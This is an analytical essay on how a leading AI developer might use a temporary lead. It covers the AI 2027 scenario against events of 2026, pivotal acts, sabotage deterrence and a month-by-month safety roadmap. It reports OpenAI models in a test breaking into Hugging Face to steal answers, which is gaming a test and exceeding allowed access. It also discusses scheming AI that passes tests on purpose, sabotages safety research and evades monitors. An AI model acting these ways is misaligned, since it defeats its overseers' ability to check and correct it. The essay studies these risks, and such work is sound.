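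OpenBrain also soon stops using its lead to make time for safety work. In February 2028 the president rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose." By April OpenBrain has a superintelligence, Safer-4, and AI systems have written most of the case that it is safe. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is close behind, so OpenBrain moves on to even more capable designs. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, but the researchers had no reliable way to know that.

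OpenBrain therefore does few of the six things Karnofsky recommends, and most of those late. It has no IAIA to turn to, and the public learns of the danger through a leak.

### What such stories can show

A scenario must include details that a general plan can skip. A plan might be to slow down if there are warning signs, but a scenario has to specify what the signs are, who sees them, who has the authority to act and how far behind the rival is. *AI 2027* suggests that the evidence may be circumstantial and that the company may already depend on the suspect system when the evidence appears. Magma's story shows that a deal with rivals may take longer to negotiate than the lead lasts.

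But a story can't show that its events are likely, because every added detail could turn out differently. Siegmann and Lifland made this point about Magma, and expected people to take such stories too seriously anyway. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their guesses about very capable AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

We also can't learn from the two endings how much slowing down would help. Humans survive in one of them because Kokotajlo and colleagues decided that three months of work would be enough to align the next model. If it had taken a year, OpenBrain would have lost its lead and still had no safe system. The writers started with the race ending because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for a way the same situation could turn out better. They acknowledge that the better ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions. They think slowing down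 was the better choice but don't recommend either ending as a plan.

### The scenario and the real 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AI to reach these levels. Their median forecasts were somewhat later. Lifland's median forecast for AI that could outdo the best human programmers was 2030.

At first, AI progress was slower than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, the jump from fully automated coding to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

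The forecast dates then moved closer again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts coding as automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. On 10 November 2026 AI Futures Project published another update. According to its title, the "intelligence explosion" looked likely in 2027 after all.

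The evidence on AI research supports the same conclusion. In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. The scenario assumes that algorithms supply half of all progress, so overall progress would be about 1.45 times as fast. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was already about twice the earlier rate, with AI responsible for most of the increase. That estimate is uncertain, so Anthropic may not have been ahead of the fictional schedule, but there is little sign that it was far behind.

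The scenario was also close on China. It put DeepCent six months behind in the middle of 2026, and in May of that year the best released Chinese model was six months behind on Epoch AI's scores. But the scenario was wrong about the gap between the leading American companies, which it put at three to nine months. AI Futures Project estimated early in 2026 that the gap was zero to two months, and the top two companies were still very close in November.

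Real companies have had warning signs too. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, whereas OpenBrain's own monitors were the first to notice its problem. The break-in suggests that a developer can miss behaviour much cruder than Agent-4's, though it doesn't show that the models had any long-term plan.

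Real AI companies have also acted differently from OpenBrain, which used its influence with the president to escape regulation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that AI executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences seemed absurd given the stakes. Fortune cites experts who say no company can credibly slow down alone.

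The closer race makes the slowdown ending harder to copy. OpenBrain could spend October 2027 on a weaker model because its nearest dangerous rival was two months behind and in China. A real American leader that did the same in late 2026 would probably have lost its lead to another American company within weeks. But both companies would be under the same government, which could slow them down together without first reaching an agreement with China. With China about six months behind, they might have time for the three months of alignment work that OpenBrain needed, if nobody stole their models first.

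## Proposals to use the lead to stop every rival

In the better ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain recovers its lead only because the president shuts down its American competitors. Some researchers have argued that a careful leader should plan from the start to use its AI to stop its rivals. The first developer would give a deliberately limited AI a single task that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this a pivotal act.

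Karnofsky's rule for deploying a risky system favours deploying sooner if the rival's threat ends once the leader has deployed. A pivotal act would meet that condition. It would also make a temporary lead permanent, so rivals have good reason to fear anyone who plans such an act.

### From decisive advantage to a limited AI

The idea that a leader could shut everyone else out is older than the current AI companies. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), who later helped develop the game-theory model of 2013, described a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This "singleton" could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thought an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to keep others from catching up. A singleton could end arms races, but if it turned out badly, no other society would be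 left to compete with it, take in its refugees or show its people a better way to live.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls the necessary lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. A lead of a few points on a capabilities index would be far too small. Even America's nuclear monopoly was probably not enough, because the country had so few bombs.

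Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that a company could get that far ahead. He discussed the question in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*. He argued that even if a team with a budget of $1 billion became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought governments were more likely to seize such a company's assets than the company was to overpower them. Another reader answered that the company would need to beat only the most important armies, not outproduce the world economy. Christiano accepted that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it took the world by surprise. The leading AI companies now spend many times $1 billion a year, so a smaller jump would be enough, but governments are watching them much more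 closely than in 2014.

MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future to what a careful developer might do with such a lead. Humanity would need a stable period to decide what it wanted. It would first have to end the period of acute risk, in which any of several developers could cause a catastrophe. Ending it would take some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was an AI that automated a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. The AI should have only the capabilities needed for those tasks, because each extra capability would make alignment harder.

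The developer would need a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. It would also need strong security, trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding of what each part of its system was doing. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that MIRI was describing the most plausible route to a good outcome and wasn't planning to build such an AI itself.

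Bostrom called an AI that carries out limited orders a genie, and one that pursues long-term goals by itself a sovereign. *Task AGI* lists reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users what they mean, stop when the task is done, and operate with no more power than the task requires. Its users have to specify what counts as doing one task well, which is easier than specifying everything people value. Still, the expected improvement is only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

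A pivotal act doesn't have to involve attacking anyone. In one example from this literature, a limited AI builds a device that scans human brains and runs copies of them on computers. Fifty researchers copied this way and run at 10,000 times normal speed could each do 10,000 years of alignment work in one year, so a one-year lead would be enough for almost any research programme. But most of the debate has been about acts that stop other developers directly.

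### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that a pivotal act is necessary and that nobody is on course to carry one out safely. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Above some level of capability, a misaligned AI would kill everyone, so its developers couldn't learn from the failure and try again.
2. Soon after one developer can build such an AI, others will be able to as well.
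3. The leader can't prevent this by holding back or by building something weaker.
4. It must therefore use its AI to stop the others.
5. Any AI capable of stopping them is itself above the dangerous level.

Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. He expects this because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms. If each of the five had, for illustration, an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, however careful the leader had been. If all the large developers held back together, they would gain time, but weaker developers would eventually catch up unless progress in both chips and software stopped worldwide.

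Many people have hoped that an AI too weak to be dangerous could stop every other developer. Yudkowsky calls this a weak pivotal act and thinks none exists. If a harmless AI could do it, people could probably find a way to do it now without AI. They can't, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would try to stop them. An AI that improved public debate might be welcome, but it wouldn't prevent a determined company from finishing its own system six months later.

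Yudkowsky's usual example of a strong enough act is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required. The AI would have to operate all over the world on a task it could never have practised, because people would notice its failed attempts long before the thousandth. It would also need abilities general enough to work on other problems. Yudkowsky compares this to driving, where nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones. The leading developer would therefore depend on the AI's aims being right in circumstances unlike any in its training.

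Given these difficulties, Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success. He says he would accept an AI that could carry out a pivotal act with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. That is reasonable only if the alternative is much worse. Someone who thinks rivals will almost certainly cause human extinction could accept that risk, but someone who puts the danger from rivals at 20 per cent should consider the pivotal act more dangerous. The biased judge in Karnofsky's rule would be making an even larger decision here, using estimates that are just as uncertain.

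### Christiano's alternative

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, agrees that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, and that getting the world not to build it is a hard policy problem. But he considers the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argues that aligned AI could speed up alignment research, provide convincing demonstrations of the danger and take up resources that a misaligned AI would otherwise use to grow. Each of these could reduce the risk, even if none eliminated it.

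Suppose the world faces a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe each year for five years. The total risk would be 41 per cent. If several modest measures together halved the annual risk and shortened the dangerous period to three years, the total would fall to 14 per cent.

Yudkowsky would answer that the measures have to work on the most reckless developer, who may ignore better alignment methods and unwelcome demonstrations. This is a serious objection to some of Christiano's examples, but it is weaker against measures that protect everyone. Repairing security holes, for example, would leave fewer systems that a reckless developer's AI could break into.

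Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about whether AI will become very useful before it becomes very dangerous. Christiano expects progress to be fairly continuous. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky expects sharper jumps. Even if progress is smooth, Christiano could still be wrong, because AI could become very dangerous before it becomes very useful.

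METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration suggests that AI may be near the point Christiano described. AI has come this far without first overpowering anyone, which favours his view. But we don't yet know whether alignment research has sped up enough to matter, or how smooth the next stage will be. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thinks Christiano's predictions have been somewhat better than Yudkowsky's, though Christiano seems to have lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. The same commenter reports that Christiano now gives only a 40 per cent chance to a slow takeoff, by his own definition of slow. If this second-hand report is accurate, Christiano has become less confident in one of the main reasons for preferring his approach.

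### How the plan changes everyone's behaviour

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to pivotal acts on different grounds. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) argues that even planning to shut down other projects by force causes harm, years before the developer has an AI that could carry out the plan. He agrees that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an AI that causes extinction, but he denies that the first developer should therefore stop them by force.

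The company would have to recruit people willing to attack other organisations. These recruits would find it hard to cooperate with outsiders, and they might stop trusting each other as the company grew. If they got a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before somebody stopped them. Employees would leave and reveal the plan, which would make rivals more desperate to finish first. In a later piece, Critch adds that a chief executive would also have to worry that such employees might use the company's AI against the company.

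In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a rival that expects the winner to destroy its business, or worse, has an enmity close to 1. A leader that is only slightly ahead then has to give up most of its precautions to stay in front. A developer that lets its rivals discover a plan to stop them could therefore make a catastrophe more likely, even if it never carries out the plan.

Keeping the plan secret might avoid this, but many employees would have to know about it. A leader also can't easily prove that it has no such plan. If its rivals believe that a sufficiently powerful AI would let it stop them, they may worry about its capabilities no matter what it says about its intentions.

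Critch thinks humanity should have a way to shut down computers that are running an out-of-control AI, but that AI companies should not develop it. Before it has AGI, a company will probably have other surprising capabilities that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate the technology. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposes an "AI immune system", with much better computer security and equipment for shutting down rogue AI. Many states and companies would each build part of it, so no single organisation would be imposing it on the rest.

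Yudkowsky replied that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. Someone would have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. He said he chose his own blunt example to be frank about how frightening such measures are. Another commenter pointed out that any system able to recognise rogue AI would be complicated, and a very capable AI might be able to hack it.

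Several of Critch's readers also thought he had missed why people consider pivotal acts, which is that they would prefer the United Nations to act but don't believe anyone can persuade it to in time. Time matters because Critch's process involves governments, companies and a good deal of construction, while recent leads in AI have lasted a few months. But Christiano notes that a pivotal act requires building an AI that Yudkowsky expects to be almost certainly fatal. Political success would be historically unusual, but Christiano still thinks it is more likely than human survival is by Yudkowsky's own estimate.

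### A small group with too much power

Even if the alignment problem were solved and the pivotal act worked, the people who ordered it would still have an AI that could defeat every government. As Christiano points out, the power to restrict computer chips worldwide would also let them dictate any other policy. States would be right to see this as a threat to their existence, and he thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly they would respond.

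A limited AI makes this problem worse in one way, because it takes orders and so tempts its users every time they use it. *Task AGI* notes that an AI with its own long-term goals mostly tempts its makers while they are building it, when they may not yet be especially powerful. The limited AI's obedience makes it safe in one sense, but it also leaves everyone dependent on the people giving the orders.

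*AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) for the research group Forethought, examines how people could use AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the help of many others, including soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do those jobs removes this protection. A head of state could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside a company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might survive as those models help build later ones. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at military planning, cyber operations or weapons research.

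A company preparing a pivotal act would deliberately create the danger of exclusive access to powerful AI, since the plan works only if nobody else has comparable systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to refuse to help with coups, checking models for hidden loyalties and giving more than one institution access to the most powerful capabilities. The first two are compatible with a pivotal act, at least in principle. Sharing access is harder to combine with one, because any of those institutions might leak the system, block the plan or use the AI for its own ends.

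### MIRI's move to an international halt

If Yudkowsky is right that a pivotal act needs a dangerous AI and that nobody knows how to align one, a careful developer has no safe way to perform it. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. In a 2023 *Time* article, Yudkowsky called on governments to stop all large training runs and to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argued the case at greater length in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI researchers have since drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training and monitors AI chips.

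The aim is still to keep everyone from building a dangerous AI, but governments would pursue it openly, with means they already have. This avoids relying on an untested AI and addresses Critch's complaint about private companies. The plan still involves force, because a treaty that covers the whole world has to deal with countries that refuse to join. That problem was part of Yudkowsky's objection to Critch's immune system.

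In MIRI's 2017 account, a good outcome would most likely depend on a careful project getting well ahead. Under a halt, a lead would no longer serve that purpose, and the leading developer should stop along with everyone else.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Other states might act before a treaty is agreed or the leader finishes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) expect them to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

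They start from the position of a state that is behind. That state may be destroyed if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, or be at the rival's mercy if the rival keeps control. Both outcomes are intolerable, so the state doesn't have to work out which is more likely before it acts. Its options range from spying and covert interference to open attacks on AI facilities. The leading state knows this and, if deterrence works, doesn't try to dominate.

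Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to disable any project whose risk it considers unacceptable, so a careful developer's confidence in its own safety work would do little to protect its project. Even an American company with a perfectly aligned AI could threaten China, because the AI would be aligned with Americans.

They are also sceptical of the main alternatives. They argue that a government project to build superintelligence in the desert would be visible from space and would alarm China long before it succeeded. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it, and nobody could verify compliance. They think a state is more likely to hold back if it expects sabotage.

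Much of the danger Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent comes from fully automated recursive self-improvement, which they call an intelligence recursion. If this made progress ten times as fast, a decade of development would take a year. They think that a state rushing through it would probably lose control, but might go ahead anyway for fear of being second. Before the first nuclear test, Arthur Compton reportedly put the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that governments in an AI race would tolerate a risk of 10 per cent or more, over 30,000 times as high.

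### What deterrence would need

Deterrence works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time, have a credible way to stop it, and have made clear what they will not accept. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that these conditions are more or less met already, because AI projects are easy to spy on and hard to protect.

Visibility may be the weakest of these. Outsiders can easily see the buildings but not how fast the work inside is progressing. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with its cooperation, could estimate the company's acceleration only within a wide range. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make a similar judgement without that access, and might have very little time to do it if the leader's research suddenly accelerated.

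The threshold is just as hard to define. Nuclear deterrence could rely on an unmistakable event, the use of a nuclear weapon. But AI's share of AI research is growing gradually, and there is no particular moment when ordinary product development becomes a bid for dominance. A state that set its threshold early would threaten projects that every large AI company is already running, while a state that set it late could miss its chance to act.

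As for credibility, a government has to believe that its rival would really attack, and that the attack would work. Let *s* be the chance that the rival disables the project in time, *G* what the leading state gains if the project succeeds, and *C* what it loses if the project is disabled. Going ahead is a bad bet when

*sC* > (1 − *s*)*G*, or *s* > *G*/(*G* + *C*).

If dominance is worth ten times the loss from a ruined project, sabotage deters the leader only if it has more than a 91 per cent chance of working. By contrast, if a nuclear attacker would lose 100 times what it hoped to gain if the other side retaliated, a 1 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. These values are invented, but they illustrate why threatening to sabotage an AI project is a weaker deterrent than threatening nuclear retaliation. A state that takes misalignment seriously is easier to deter, because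 success is worth less to it.

In a 2025 commentary, the RAND analysts Michael Mazarr, Karl Mueller and Iskander Rehman questioned whether the arrangement would be stable. David Abecassis of MIRI argued the same year that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more favorable, arguing that deterrence is worth pursuing, especially if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's dominance is near. Mutual deterrence, it argues, would also slow both sides down. But it describes sabotage as unlikely to halt AI permanently and capable of escalating into war.

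Better security could make this more likely. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. A careful developer needs excellent security to keep reckless developers from stealing its model, but that security also removes the milder options that a nervous foreign government would otherwise try first.

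Hendrycks and colleagues have partial answers. They want governments to agree in advance on how each side would escalate, to build large data centres away from cities, and to use inspections to separate threatening projects from ordinary AI services. They say AI systems might one day inspect a facility without revealing its secrets to the other side. They don't think states could escape the standoff by fortifying their data centres, since putting the largest ones underground would take three to five times as long as normal construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Even rumours of such a plan could cause alarm, so they suggest an understanding not to try, like the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences.

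They also don't expect the standoff to last for decades. States that want the benefits of more capable AI would have a reason to accept inspections, because rivals are less likely to attack a project they can examine. On this view, the threat of sabotage helps bring about an agreement, and whether the leader can keep developing AI depends on what it is willing to let rivals inspect.

### The Manhattan Trap

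A government might still conclude that it should race and hope to finish before anyone can stop it. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. He thinks the United States must stay ahead of China and that every month of lead will also help with safety.

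*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premise that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and argues that this makes racing to build it a mistake. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to arrive too suddenly for rivals to keep up, and it would have to undermine their nuclear deterrents. A nuclear-armed rival that understood this would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the project was finished.

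The leader could avoid a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence can do, don't know about the project, or expect to win the race themselves. The case for racing assumes that rivals do understand, and Katzke and Futerman think a project of the necessary scale probably can't be kept secret. If rivals expect to win, the race is close and the leader may lose it. A larger lead therefore makes victory more likely but also gives rivals more reason to attack.

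Even if the state avoids a war, it may lose control of its AI. A system able to defeat the world's strongest armed forces could presumably defeat those of the country that built it. The sudden leap in capability that would make the AI decisive would also leave the least time for safety work. If the state does keep control, the few people in charge of the AI could end democracy at home, much as Davidson and colleagues fear.

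*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would worsen existing disputes and could help turn a crisis in the Taiwan Strait into a war. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so its future would matter even more to both sides.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Invented payoffs for one state show the difference:

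| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

With these payoffs, the state should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. If inspections would reveal cheating early enough to raise the payoff of 0 to 1, it needs to be only half sure. But if racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of trust would be enough by itself.

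The answer therefore depends on whether winning alone is better than mutual restraint. A government that expects alignment to be easy and its rivals not to attack could reasonably think winning alone is better. Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who say superintelligence will be powerful enough to defeat any state but don't worry much about war or loss of control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to make a related case that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

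Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. That may be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is a poor description of the companies now in the lead, which sell their models to the public and use them to build the next ones, often on the same kinds of chips. Inspectors could confirm that a data centre exists and count its chips, but they would also have to find out what the company was using them for, the same difficulty that Barnard and colleagues found with nuclear plants.

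## A plan for spending a lead of a few months on safety

A careful company that can't stop its rivals or reach an agreement with them can still use its own lead to work on safety. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research complained that there were few detailed public plans for doing so, even though AI might be able to replace a top researcher by 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project have since written one.

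### How much time each plan allows

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranked the situations a developer might face by how much political will there is to reduce the danger, and how much time that will buys for safety work:

| Plan | Who makes time for safety work | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
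| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | A leading company that is willing to spend its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team with little support from its company | Very little |

Greenblatt added a Plan E for a company where almost nobody is working on the problem, so the first job is to create the will to work on it. He estimated the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. After weighing how likely each situation was, he concluded that people should mostly try to improve Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

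*Ten people on the inside* considers a company in roughly the Plan D situation and argues that about ten thoughtful employees could substantially reduce the risk from the company's AI. Many more people who worry about the danger would be outside the company, so they should prepare research that the ten could use.

Greenblatt and Larsen's 2026 alignment roadmap, a supplement to *AI 2040*, is about Plan C. They assume that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. But they also assume that the leaders lean towards continuing and will take a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning, so the roadmap is advice for a company much less careful than Magma. Greenblatt and Larsen call it a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than a finished plan.

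They don't think Plan C is the best course for the world. Larsen led the work on *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. Plan C is for a company whose government hasn't arranged anything like that.

### The four phases

The first phase, preparation, lasts until AI triples the pace of research labour at the company or can do virtually all of the work that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Greenblatt and Larsen expect AI before that point to be too weak to threaten humanity directly and not useful enough to transform safety research.

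*Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, an earlier plan for Magma, uses a similar threshold. It advises Magma to scale up its AI aggressively before reaching that threshold and to spend most of its safety resources on preparation, which means warning people about the risks, getting ready to use AI for safety research, and building extremely strong security.

On Cotra's assumptions, tripling research labour would speed up overall progress by only about 37 per cent. METR's central estimate of Anthropic's acceleration is well above that, so at least one company may already have left the first phase, though the low end of METR's range is below 37 per cent.

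In the second phase, the company keeps making its AI more capable and uses it for safety work. By now the AI may be able to do serious damage by scheming, which means hiding its real aims while working against the people overseeing it. The company also has to monitor and restrain any AI it doesn't trust, so that the AI can do useful work without getting a chance to cause a catastrophe.

Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that a scheming AI would secretly shape the aims of its successors, since it would write their code and produce their training data. Their next concern is sabotage of safety research, followed by the AI gaining political influence, for instance over the company itself. They rank escape below all of these. Most of the computing power an AI would want is inside the leading company, so a misaligned AI might do better to stay.

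The company should also use AI to gain time. It could develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement, or demonstrate the dangers convincingly enough that governments become willing to accept a delay. Greenblatt and Larsen also list research on weapons, such as missiles and drones for attacking data centres, but they acknowledge that this is dangerous, partly because a misaligned AI might take control of the weapons.

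The third phase, which uses up most of the lead, is a pause in making AI generally more capable. It ends with the handoff, when the company lets AI systems take over managing further AI development. In the fourth phase, those systems build their own successors and decide how to deal with rivals.

### Why the pause comes late

Greenblatt and Larsen want the company to pause when its AI reaches the minimum level for a handoff. An AI at this level could do AI research and safety research without people, and could manage the whole effort, provided it was aligned and the company had fixed any narrow weaknesses. An AI can be this capable without being trustworthy, so the company would use the pause to make it trustworthy.

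The main reason to wait until then is that better AI gets more safety research done in each month of pause. Researchers can also study a system close to the one they will have to trust. This assumes that the company can get that far without a catastrophe, which means that most of the danger lies beyond the minimum level.

The roadmap gives rough estimates of how much AI would speed up safety research. The speed-up should be smaller than for capabilities research, because safety research is harder to check. In one estimate, the safety speed-up equals the speed-up in AI research labour raised to the power of 0.6. If AI made that labour 3 times as fast, safety research would go about 1.9 times as fast (3^0.6), rising to about 5.1 times (15^0.6) if the labour were 15 times as fast. The roadmap puts the average safety speed-up between those two points at about 3.

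Pausing any later would also cause problems. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that a company should hand off to AI only slightly more capable than the handoff requires, because smarter AI is more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. There is also little need for smarter AI at that point, since AI that only matches top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as they do.

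### A six-month lead, month by month

Suppose the leader's AI triples the pace of research labour on 1 January 2027, and its only serious rival is six months behind. These dates are invented. Both companies then need another six months to reach the minimum level for a handoff:

| Date | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Reaches the tripling threshold and starts the second phase | Six months behind |
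| 1 July 2027 | Reaches the minimum level and pauses | Reaches the tripling threshold |
| 1 December 2027 | Hands off | One month from the minimum level |
| 1 January 2028 | Its AI has managed development for a month | Reaches the minimum level |

If AI also multiplies the pace of research labour by 15 at the minimum level, the rule in the roadmap implies that five months of pause produce about 25 months of safety research at the old human pace. The six months before the pause add another 18 months of research, at the average speed-up of 3.

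If the leader started its five-month pause in January instead, it would resume in June and still reach the minimum level on 1 December. But its AI would speed up safety research only 1.9 times during the pause, so those five months would produce less than 10 months of work instead of 25. The leader would also have no time left to study the AI it was about to trust.

The late pause is riskier if something goes wrong outside the company. If the rival's research unexpectedly doubles in speed on 1 July, the rival reaches the minimum level on 1 October, two months before the planned handoff. If the rival steals the leader's weights on 1 September and has enough chips to run them, the lead disappears that day. In both cases the leader has to choose between handing off to an AI it hasn't finished checking and letting the rival go first. If the leader had paused in January, it could have changed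 its plans while the stakes were lower.

### Why some of the lead remains

In the example, the leader keeps one month of its lead for after the handoff. The AI now in charge still has to align each of its successors, which takes effort that a reckless rival would put into capabilities.

Redwood Research describes this extra effort as a tax. Suppose an AI that devoted all its effort to capabilities would need one month to become strong enough to protect the world. If keeping its successors safe takes as much effort as making them more capable, it needs two months. A rival that starts from the same level and skips the safety work needs only one, so the leader must be at least a month ahead. If safety takes ten times as much effort as capabilities, the leader must be ten months ahead.

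Redwood Research thinks that if the AI is in good enough condition at the handoff, it would have a high chance, perhaps over 90 per cent, of managing with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. The AI could also gain time by making deals with rivals, calling for regulation or, more alarmingly, sabotaging foreign projects. But the 90 per cent estimate applies only if the handoff goes well, which is a large part of the problem. The developer also won't know how big the safety tax will be when it has to decide how much lead to keep.

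A company could easily have reasons to pause for longer, such as evidence of scheming or slow progress towards a safe handoff, at the same time as stronger competition gives it a reason to pause for less time.

### What the AI must be fit to do

In a handoff, AI takes over almost all the work of building better AI, along with dealing with outside dangers and making strategic decisions. Redwood Research points out that it isn't enough for the AI not to be scheming. It must also do good work that people can't check, such as judging whether a new alignment method will still work on a much smarter system. An honest AI with poor judgement could still cause a catastrophe.

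The AI doesn't have to be perfect. If it is good enough, it will make its successors better aligned and wiser, and they will do the same for theirs. Redwood Research calls the range of good-enough starting points the Basin of Good Deference. The process could also work in reverse, with each generation passing on its faults. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to get into.

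People would still decide the largest questions, such as who governs the Earth in the long run. The AI should accept correction from a group of people or a human-run institution. Redwood Research gives part of the US government as an example. A company preparing for a handoff must therefore decide who will give the AI orders, which again raises the danger of a small group seizing power.

The handoff could also happen in stages. If the AI is good at safety research but poor at strategy, people can continue to make the strategic decisions, but only as long as they can keep up with AI that thinks many times faster than they do.

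### Testing work that nobody can check

Greenblatt and Larsen's main method is to build tests of the AI's behaviour, use them to improve it, and hold some tests back to check whether the improvement carries over. This is standard in machine learning. It fails if the AI is scheming, because a schemer can pass the tests on purpose (Karnofsky's King Lear problem).

The company therefore has to deal with scheming first. Its researchers could deliberately create misaligned models and test which methods detect or fix the misalignment. They could train a model to behave like a schemer, but it might be too different from a real schemer for the results to carry over. A model that became a schemer during fairly normal training would be better evidence, if they could catch one.

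To test an AI's judgement, researchers can ask it hard questions whose answers they already know or can find out later. They could give it only the knowledge available in 2005, ask it for a strategy, and assess that strategy with hindsight. They could also check whether it rediscovers unpublished safety research, or ask it to design a rocket without any trial launches, then build the rocket to see whether it works. Researchers would have to hope that an AI that reasons well about physics also reasons well about AI safety. Training it on such problems would probably make it more capable in general, which could speed up the race.

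Greenblatt and Larsen think that if the company catches its AI scheming, the company should reconsider how it uses the AI, tell the public and keep records that outsiders can verify. It should try to prevent the AI from learning that it has been caught. Training the AI not to repeat the behaviour may be a mistake, since the AI could learn to avoid detection instead. The company should also use the evidence to argue for an international slowdown. But Greenblatt and Larsen warn that governments may not be convinced, and that companies may repeatedly catch their AI scheming and still use it.

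### Stopping earlier, going further or matching a rival

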